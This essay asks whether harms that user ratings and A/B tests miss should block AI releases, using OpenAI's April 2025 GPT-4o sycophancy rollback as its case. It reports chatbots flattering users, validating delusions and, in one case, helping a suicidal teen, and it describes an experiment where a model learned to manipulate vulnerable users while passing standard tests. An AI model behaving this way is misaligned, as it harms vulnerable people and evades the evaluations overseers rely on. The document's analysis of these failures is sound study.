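# Whether harms that user ratings and A/B tests cannot detect should block the release of an AI model

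## How chat model updates are tested and approved

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model that its developer replaces several times a year, often without changing the name that users see. Each new version answers a little differently, so the developer has to decide whether it is good enough to release. Developers base that decision partly on how often users press the thumbs-up button, which of two answers they prefer, and whether they come back the next day. These figures miss some harms, because users may like an answer that is bad for them, and a dangerous answer may appear in too few conversations to noticeably change the averages.

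Some people think harms that user ratings and A/B tests cannot detect should block a release outright. Others would weigh them against the new version's benefits, or release it and repair the damage as it is discovered. The dispute became practical in April 2025, when OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, released an update to its GPT-4o model after good test results, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

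### How an update is made

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains how the company builds and approves updates. The account probably applies beyond OpenAI. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), who works on this kind of training, called the checks it describes standard practice.

Engineers start with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of writing to continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. OpenAI says its signals are meant to measure, among other things,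 whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights shape the resulting model.

To turn user reactions into a reward signal, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would react, because most answers get no rating. Lambert explains that a textbook reward model learns from pairs of answers where a person chose one over the other, whereas thumbs-up data consist of answers rated individually.

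An experiment at Meta shows how much the weights matter. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They also put a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts, an emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. They then tested the versions on users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the 0.1 version earned 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version 28% more, so a team that looked only at hearts would have shipped the 0.3 version. But the helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the 0.1 version and 16% in the 0.3 version, and safety scores slipped in both. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, so the 0.3 version also began saying goodbye to people who were not leaving, and the share of its replies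 containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

OpenAI's engineers usually test many small changes to the training recipe separately, then combine them into one candidate model. They had released five major updates to GPT-4o in this way in the year after its launch in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. A developer can also change behaviour without retraining, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. That is easier, but it has a more limited effect than retraining, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's published report on the testing and safety of a model.)

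### The checks at OpenAI in spring 2025

OpenAI put each finished candidate through four kinds of check. The first on its list was offline evaluation, which tests a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts without live users. OpenAI had sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Scores are easy to compare because every candidate is given the same prompts, but they cover only what somebody thought to include.

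Expert spot checks were meant to fill that gap. Experienced staff who knew the Model Spec well talked to each candidate model and judged how it behaved. OpenAI informally calls these checks "vibe checks" and acknowledged that they depend partly on taste. They produce an opinion, perhaps a vague one, that a model seems fine or seems off.

OpenAI used safety evaluations to check whether the candidate met its safety bar. These included tests of how the model answered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For the most capable new models, OpenAI also tested whether they helped with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These models also went through red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find new ways it can go wrong.

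The last check was a small A/B test, in which the company gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new version. The comparison uses aggregate metrics, which are single numbers that summarise many users or conversations. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

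None of those metrics requires anyone to read the conversations. A company can also grade a sample of real conversations for a specific behaviour, such as flattery, either during an A/B test or after release. This is called online measurement. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April, online or offline, but reported using online measurement for it when it launched GPT-5 that August.

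The two accounts of the process differ only on whether spot checks come before or after A/B tests. OpenAI listed the spot checks first. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidates, kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and ran A/B tests on those. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then did its vibe check on the favourite. The order hardly matters for the April update, because the people who made the decision had both results.

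Of these checks, the safety evaluations were the ones that could block a launch. OpenAI described them as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", such as somebody who wants help with a crime. The company also measured deception and hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, and was extending those tests, but it used the results more to track progress over time than to block a launch. So if a model treated ordinary users badly, the checks that might catch it were mostly ones whose results OpenAI could overrule.

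OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated ten days before the GPT-4o release, adds a second, more formal check. It covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It does not cover how a chatbot behaves toward its users. If a model reaches "High" capability in one of the three areas, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

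### Hard gates and weighted tradeoffs

The Preparedness Framework is an example of a hard gate, a rule that blocks a model's release if it fails any one requirement, whatever its other merits. The British driving test works the same way. One serious or dangerous fault fails a candidate, however well they drive otherwise, according to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*. Candidates can still pass with up to 15 minor faults, so a hard gate need not require perfection, but someone has to decide which faults should block a release.

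Under a weighted tradeoff, a harm counts against a model, but enough benefit can outweigh it. Most people choose a flat this way, accepting a long commute if the rent is low enough. A company might give each outcome *x* a weight *w*, add up *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … with harms counted as negative terms, and release the new version if its total is higher than the old one's. A hard gate adds a condition that the new version must meet however high its total is, for example that the rate of some harm *h* must stay below a limit *L*.

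Two rules for deciding whether to release a product change predate chatbots. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft and other firms make go/no-go decisions with an "overall evaluation criterion", which can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several. Spotify uses a different rule, described in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024). A change must improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, and every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, must be shown not to have dropped by more than a margin fixed in advance. A gain in a success metric cannot make up for a failed guardrail. Spotify also checks other metrics for significant deterioration, such as a rise in the share of users whose app crashes.

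Approval rules also commonly combine automatic blocks with human review. *AgentX* (2026), on automated experiments with recommender systems, describes a rule that blocks a change if it severely worsens a protected metric. If the decline is moderate, human reviewers decide, and they can approve the change if the gain is large enough.

A release gate can also protect the wrong thing, such as popularity. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier models had received in A/B tests. They proposed using the score to block any release that users would give fewer hearts. Because hearts mainly capture a positive tone, they recommended separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety as well. Even with those checks, a model trained to flatter less might well be blocked for its lower score.

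OpenAI's process in spring 2025 was also mixed. Checks for misuse and catastrophic harm could block a release, and OpenAI used its judgement on everything else. Adding a harm to the blocking checks requires a way to detect it, as well as a decision that it is serious. Spotify's guardrails work because podcast minutes are easy to count. If a harm does not show up in such counts, the check needs another trigger, such as a purpose-built test or a warning from an expert who has used the model.

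### Two ways a harm escapes the metrics

Harms can fail to show up in user ratings and A/B tests for two reasons. One is that users rate the harmful behaviour highly or come back for it, which is called rewarded harm. Suppose a woman shows the chatbot a furious email to her sister about their mother's will and asks whether to send it tonight. The model tells her that the email is brave, that her anger is entirely justified and that she owes nobody her silence. She presses thumbs-up and sends it. The sisters stop speaking, and she returns every evening that week to talk about it. Both her rating and her return visits count as successes on the company's dashboard.

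In this case, the metric moves in the wrong direction. Adding users to the A/B test would, if anything, make the problem worse, because the company would become more confident in a misleading result.

A bug in a Microsoft experiment gave users of its search engine, Bing, very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user then rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were useless. Bing's analysts concluded that they should count how often people came back, because satisfied users return. That measure was sensible for a search engine, where the poor results had annoyed users, but it is much less useful for a chatbot that people return to because it flatters them.

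Rare harms affect so few users or conversations that they barely change the averages. Suppose a student who has not slept for four nights writes that the number plates on his street contain messages for him. The model would nearly always respond with care and suggest that he talk to someone, but this time it treats the plates as a puzzle and helps him decode them. He gets frightened, presses thumbs-down and never opens the app again. Both reactions correctly indicate a problem, but they are one click and one lost user among millions, and a small A/B test may well not include him. More data would help in this case, at least in principle, and so would deliberately searching for conversations like his.

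A harm can also raise the averages by an amount too small for anyone to notice, as it would have if the student had been delighted with the decoded messages and had come back every night for more. Emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot at the expense of other relationships or the user's wellbeing, probably often has this effect, since dependent users by definition keep coming back. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that emotional dependency was hard to measure partly because it was very important and seemed to be uncommon. By November the company had made emotional reliance one of its standard tests before release, according to the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

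Training on user ratings can by itself make a model harmful to a small group of users in ways that standard tests miss. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the model as if it were a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise that 2% from cues in their background and encouraged them to give in, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

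All of those users were simulated by language models, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones included hints that they were gullible or dependent, although the team still found the effect without those hints. The experiment is good evidence that a model can end up like this without anyone intending it. It cannot show how often this happens with real users, because its users were simulated.

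## The April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model that it had trained partly on ratings from real users, whereas Williams and colleagues had trained their small model on ratings from simulated ones. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's post announcing that it had withdrawn the update.

Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from that post, OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, and the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and some of the employees who spoke to the Times did so anonymously, but the accounts agree on most of the story. OpenAI did not publish the test scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the update's lead was.

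### Changes to the training

OpenAI says the update included better use of user feedback, better use of memory (the feature that carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what that primary signal measures.

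Changes that look harmless one at a time can together make training favour flattery, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If a first change leaves the primary signal with 70% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one 0.62. Training still favours frankness, so a test of this change alone would show no problem. If a second change then cuts the primary signal's weight to 50%, the scores become 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours flattery. The switch happens when the thumbs signal's weight passes 3/7, or about 43%.

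OpenAI was less sure about the other factors. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the staff who later examined the update concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

GPT-4o had already been trained on user approval before thumbs ratings were added. People involved in its training told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices (*Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, To Vima's reprint of the Journal's article from early 2026). The thumbs signal therefore seems to have pushed the model further in a direction it was already going, which would fit the complaints about earlier versions.

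The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on 28 April that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025). Neither of OpenAI's posts lists the launch prompt among the causes. OpenAI has not said whether the A/B testers used the model with a different prompt. If they did, they rated something slightly different from what everyone else received.

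### What the checks found

Staff called the winning candidate model HH. In the A/B tests, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI said more vaguely that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI wrote that offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good", and it reported no failed safety evaluation. These results were no evidence that HH avoided flattering people, because the checks that could block a release dealt mostly with misuse and OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

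That gap was probably not due to ignorance of the risk. The Model Spec already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, where a model reflects a user's attitudes back, but had not made either line of research part of its release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on its own.

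However, a test might not have settled whether to release the update. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", then asked what they would have shown. A sycophancy test produces a score, and someone still has to decide which score is bad enough to stop a launch.

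The warning came from expert testers, some of whom, OpenAI says, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI adds that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The Times's sources gave a more definite account. A member of Model Behavior, the team that did the vibe check, said the team found HH off, too eager to keep the conversation going and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both this account and OpenAI's could be true, since a team can discuss a concern in a chat channel without recording it as a formal finding, and over-the-top validation is partly a matter of tone. But OpenAI's account suggests that the company overruled a hunch, while the employees' account suggests that it launched HH after testers had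 more or less diagnosed the fault.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said that launching was the wrong decision.

The rise in users returning daily was weaker evidence for launching the update than it looked. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount. This does not show that heavy use hurt anybody, because lonely or unhappy people may use chatbots more, but it was a reason not to treat more frequent use as clearly good.

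The public does not know who made the decision or what standard they applied. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former technologists from US consumer protection and antitrust agencies, lists both among its open questions, along with how the update scored on OpenAI's internal benchmarks and how the company checked that its fixes had worked. Some answers may come out through the courts or regulators. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including model sycophancy and user engagement, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

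### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Its *Model Release Notes* for that day describe "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's responses, which made it "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This may be the same trait the Model Behavior team had disliked, described as an improvement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. That same Friday, a user told him the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).

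Over the weekend, users posted examples. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. In one that Georgetown Law cites, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". The posts show that the model would give such answers, but they are poor evidence of how often it did so when someone was serious, because many people were baiting it by then.

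OpenAI spent two days watching early usage, internal signals and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. HH had been ChatGPT's default model for about four days.

### Why the rollback did not end the problem

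The version OpenAI restored was the update of 27 March, which staff called GG. OpenAI told users that it had "more balanced" behaviour, but people had complained about its flattery too. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* linked that update to Reddit threads, some with thousands of upvotes, in which users found the model relentlessly cheerful and unwilling to push back on even their worst ideas. In a post on 27 April, quoted by Fortune, Altman admitted that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" and blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which included GG.

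OpenAI could have gone back to a model older than GG, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So it accepted a milder form of sycophancy to keep those gains. That may have been reasonable, since hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT for work and study, and an older model would have given some of them worse answers. But it also returned users to a model whose personality Altman had criticised in public two days earlier.

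After the rollback, the release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o, an adjustment to its instructions for generating images, before GPT-5 replaced it as the default on 7 August. If the notes are complete, GG was the default for about 100 days after the rollback, in addition to the four weeks before HH. They may not be complete, since OpenAI conceded after the episode that its notes had contained too little information.

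Later testing supports the view that GPT-4o remained unusually sycophantic. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared it with GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. They wrote 14 opening prompts about conspiracy theories, symptoms of mania or psychosis, and home-made science. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded each reply for eight behaviours. Four of these were harmful (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice), and GPT-4o showed about three times as much of those four per turn as GPT-5.

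The tests took place after GPT-5 came out, long after OpenAI had rolled back HH. Nobody seems to have run the same conversations on HH, so the study cannot show how much the rollback helped. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the team used.

There are also signs that the trouble began before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. GG did not come out until 27 March, so many of these users' conversations were probably with an earlier version.

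Reddit posts point to an even earlier start. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum by theme. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise in May 2024, when OpenAI first released GPT-4o. The team then ran a statistical test on the posts in chronological order, as if monitoring the forum live. The test raised an alert once a theme had clearly grown by more than 5% over its earlier level. The first alert for therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, six months before HH.

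An alert about therapy does not necessarily indicate harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy, excluding those that also mentioned companionship, were personal stories of ChatGPT helping someone. The researchers also chose the theme with hindsight, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. Still, their result makes it unlikely that emotional dependence on ChatGPT began with the April 2025 update. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

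### The Times's count of mental health crises

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. They report that the chatbot told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits in another dimension, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a simulation.

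These cases should not be attributed to HH, because the article places them across the spring and summer of 2025, and HH was available for only a few days in that period. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI had released HH. He died in April, and his parents later sued the company. At times the chatbot suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, at the end, gave him practical help with the method.

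Records like his are strong evidence of what the model did, but they do not by themselves establish whether he would have lived if it had answered differently. A court may have to decide that.

The total is much weaker evidence about cause than the individual records. Journalists look for people who have been harmed, and those people or their families have to be willing to talk. Nobody knows how many similar crises went unreported, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT. Someone entering a manic episode may stay up all night typing to a chatbot because of the mania. The chatbot could still make the episode worse, but a list of cases cannot show whether heavy use did so or was only a symptom.

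ChatGPT has so many users that it is harder to tell whether the chatbot contributed to the crises the Times found. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. Among so many people, some crises would coincide with long conversations even if the chatbot affected nobody. The Times may equally have found only a tiny fraction of the people whom GPT-4o harmed.

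Counts from support groups have the same weakness. To Vima reports that the Human Line Project, which helps people after chatbot-related delusions, had compiled about 300 cases, most involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for most ChatGPT users, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. Comparing models would require the number of crises per user or per hour of conversation. Such lists also leave out people the model helped. The same article opens with a man in Arizona who believes GPT-4o talked him out of suicide.

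OpenAI's A/B test of HH could have provided better evidence because it was a randomised comparison. If the company had checked both groups' conversations for signs of distress, and the groups had been big enough, a difference between them would have been hard to attribute to anything but HH. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

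### What one case can prove

The April 2025 update shows that a chat model can be unfit for release even if users prefer it and return to it more often. HH did well on both measures, but it had a fault serious enough that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This conclusion does not depend on the crisis cases, because OpenAI itself said that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

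The HH launch doesn't show how often an update wins its A/B test and still does harm. People study it because it went wrong in public, and an update that won its test and did no harm would never have made the news. The launch also doesn't show how reliable the expert testers are. They were right about HH, but they may have had doubts about other updates that turned out fine. A rule that blocks a launch whenever testers object would hold back few updates if they object to one candidate in 20, but it would stop a lot of good ones if they object to half. OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider work this out.

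The harm from HH was detectable, though some accounts say no test could have detected it. Staff noticed something wrong by talking to the model. Members of the public noticed on the first day, and within two days there were enough complaints for OpenAI to act. The company's aggregate metrics and fixed sets of prompts did not reveal the fault, and OpenAI chose to believe those results.

The A/B testers' approval and the public's later objections were probably both sincere. Someone in an A/B test sees one pleasant answer at a time and has no reason to think the model is praising everyone else just as highly. Once the whole user base had HH, people compared screenshots and the praise looked absurd. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may be more sensitive to flattery than most, and a minority can hate a model even while its average rating goes up.

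The complaints, though, were mostly about annoying flattery, which is easy to catch. A model that flattered people more skilfully might do as much damage without anyone posting screenshots to mock it. Georgetown Law notes that experts have warned about this risk.

GG comes closer to that case than HH does. Its flattery drew complaints but did not cause an emergency, and it had real technical improvements to weigh against them. Nobody has reported whether the Model Behavior team objected to it before launch. GG is the better example of a harm that both the metrics and the public missed, although the evidence that it harmed people is somewhat indirect.

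The episode is also weaker support for a hard gate than it first appears. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with model behaviour as reasons to block a launch. But any test result or tester's verdict that could trigger such a gate could also have stopped HH under a weighted tradeoff, if OpenAI had given the warning more weight. In April, OpenAI lacked a measurement of the fault and the willingness to trust the people who had noticed it.

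HH offers some support for fixing problems after release, since OpenAI replaced it within about four days. GG is harder to reconcile with that approach, because Altman had publicly called its personality a problem before the rollback began, yet it remained the default until GPT-5 arrived in August.

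## The case for a hard gate

On 2 May 2025, four days after it began withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised something close to a hard gate on how its models behave. It said its safety reviewers would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to acting on proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". A proxy measurement is indirect, such as a flattery score on invented prompts used in place of a measure of harm to real users. A qualitative signal could be a tester's feeling that something is off. OpenAI had that kind of signal in April and overruled it.

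OpenAI said hands-on testing had always counted in red teaming and high-level safety checks. It now thought such testing should count in the same way for everyday behaviour, because so many people depended on its models in their daily lives.

OpenAI's promise is looser than the driving test, though. It said it would approve each model's behaviour by "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", which sounds more like a weighted tradeoff. It set no limit on flattery, did not say how many testers would have to object to block a launch, and named nobody with the power to stop one. The only practice it clearly gave up was treating a good A/B result as enough.

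### What the attorneys general demanded

On 9 December 2025, a group of Attorneys General (2025), who enforce consumer protection law in US states and territories, demanded testing in a letter about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter went to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It had 42 signatories, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, in which Dave Sunday, one of the four who led the group, said companies must ensure products are safe "before going to market".

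Three of the letter's 16 numbered demands concern what happens before a release:

- Companies should perform "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before offering a model to the public, to ensure that it does not produce potentially harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs (demand 2).
- They should let independent third parties, such as academics and civil society groups, evaluate systems before release without retaliation, and publish the findings without the company's approval (demand 8c).
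- They should publicly commit to releasing the results of safety tests, including tests for sycophantic and delusional outputs, before each rollout (demand 12).

The attorneys general did not name a test, set a maximum rate of bad answers or state that a failed test must stop a launch. The closest they came to a gate was the word "ensure", which, read literally, would require a model that never flatters anyone harmfully. No developer could promise that. Their definition of a delusional output is broader, covering anything false or likely to mislead, including answers that make the chatbot seem human. A gate with that definition and no tolerance would block every chatbot on the market. "Reasonable and appropriate" presumably allows a less strict standard, but the companies would have to guess what it is.

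The attorneys general based their letter on duties that companies already have, such as warning customers of risks and not marketing defective products, and said that failing to add safeguards might breach them. They asked for a commitment by 16 January 2026, though the letter itself is not a law. They also cited OpenAI's own account of HH as evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a model more sycophantic.

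### Users do not correct a harm they enjoy

If an app keeps crashing, people complain or leave, which gives the company a reason to fix it. Advocates of a gate argue that this correction never happens when users reward a model's harmful behavior.

The best evidence that user ratings can miss harms comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a version that affirmed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it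 with similar questions.

Asking users more careful questions might not help much. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they might also have rated it well in a survey about honesty. In another of the experiments, some people were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but its advice influenced them just as much.

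These results do not show lasting damage. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, and they compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral version. But ratings went up while people's willingness to make amends went down, which is enough for the argument about metrics.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to solve the problem, since developers gain users from the same behaviour that does the harm. They suggested that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release. An audit only measures that behaviour, but one of the team, Dan Jurafsky, seemed to want something firmer. In a Stanford news article (2026), he called sycophancy a safety issue that "needs regulation and oversight" and asked for stricter standards to stop "morally unsafe models" from spreading.

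Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two further gaps in user metrics. First, a user rates an answer within seconds, whereas regret or dependence may take weeks to develop, and the company rarely finds out. Second, the metrics cover only the person typing, so the sister who receives the furious email cannot rate the answer. Anderson and colleagues do not propose a gate, however. They want companies to offer a mode designed for long-term wellbeing, which users could choose and whose advice they could overrule. A reader could accept their whole account of the problem and still think that blocking releases is the wrong response.

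It would also not be enough to stop training on thumbs-up data, which Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, called risky after the HH episode. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Lowe in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), argues that A/B testing pushes models toward sycophancy too. If a company makes a dozen candidate models and ships the one users like best, that model will tend to be sycophantic even if none of them was trained to flatter.

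### A number tends to beat a worry

Advocates of a gate doubt that a company that weighs everything will give a tester's unease as much weight as it deserves, though in principle it could. Lambert estimates that a developer like OpenAI looks at hundreds of signals before a release. He writes that researchers make their careers by improving measurable scores, and that with so many scores available they easily come to believe nothing important is missing. A model can still seem strange in a way that is hard to describe, and the people who notice may start to doubt themselves.

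Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, thought the biggest mistake with HH was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

Part of the problem is that people deciding on a release discount testers' complaints as uncertain but don't discount A/B test results in the same way. Suppose an A/B test shows that 2% more users return each day, with a narrow margin of error, while three testers say the model feels wrong. The 2% looks more reliable than the complaint, but the margin of error applies only to the number of users who returned. Whether those users are better off is about as uncertain as the testers' complaint.

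Mowshowitz would give the expert testers a veto. If they collectively think something is off, the company cannot launch the model unless it persuades them to approve it. At the very least, he argues, the company must find out why the model seems wrong before deciding to release it anyway. He read OpenAI's May promise as granting a form of this veto, though he was stunned that OpenAI had not already treated such warnings as reasons to block a release.

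Such a veto might have delayed HH by only a few days. Testers were reportedly already discussing sycophancy, so a manager required to ask what was wrong would probably have got a useful answer. The company could then have written some prompts to test for flattery, compared HH's score with GG's, and weighed the difference against the A/B results.

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in a New York Times essay of October 2025, which appears in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, that a developer can check for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing power. He has also said he hopes OpenAI will build a test for every goal in its Model Spec. A company can usually measure the harms that somebody has already thought of instead of just worrying about them. The veto matters more for faults that nobody has anticipated, which Mowshowitz considers the larger gap in OpenAI's process.

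Software engineers have a similar reason for not relying on averages. *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a release process for AI agents that separately counts the cases a new version fixes and the cases it breaks. If an update fixes eight cases in a hundred and breaks three, the average rises by five points, and anyone who looks only at the average will miss the three broken cases. The process lets the developer decide how many broken cases are too many.

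### Deciding before the launch date

A company can set a limit on flattery before anyone knows which model it will block. By the time a candidate is finished, a team has spent months on it, the A/B results may be good, and a competitor may have just released something better. Each reason for making an exception may sound sensible, but the people judging those reasons want to launch.

As an example of this pressure, Adler notes that after the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines in early 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI's founding charter, however, had warned against a race that left too little time for safety. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), William Tong, who signed the letter, said that AI companies were in an "arms race" to deploy more powerful and profitable technology.

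A gate also shifts the burden of proof. In April, launching was the default and doubters had to justify a delay. Adler wants the company to have to justify launching instead. When he led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, his team found that users of a text-based game built on its models were generating sexual stories, some involving children. The staff also worried about how intensely people became attached to chatbots, and they had no good tools for managing the risk. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses. When Altman announced in October 2025 that the company had mitigated the mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults, Adler responded that the company should prove it had mitigated them.

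To counter the same pressure, the Attorneys General also demand that companies separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety and name executives responsible for sycophancy and for releases, with safety counting toward those executives' performance reviews.

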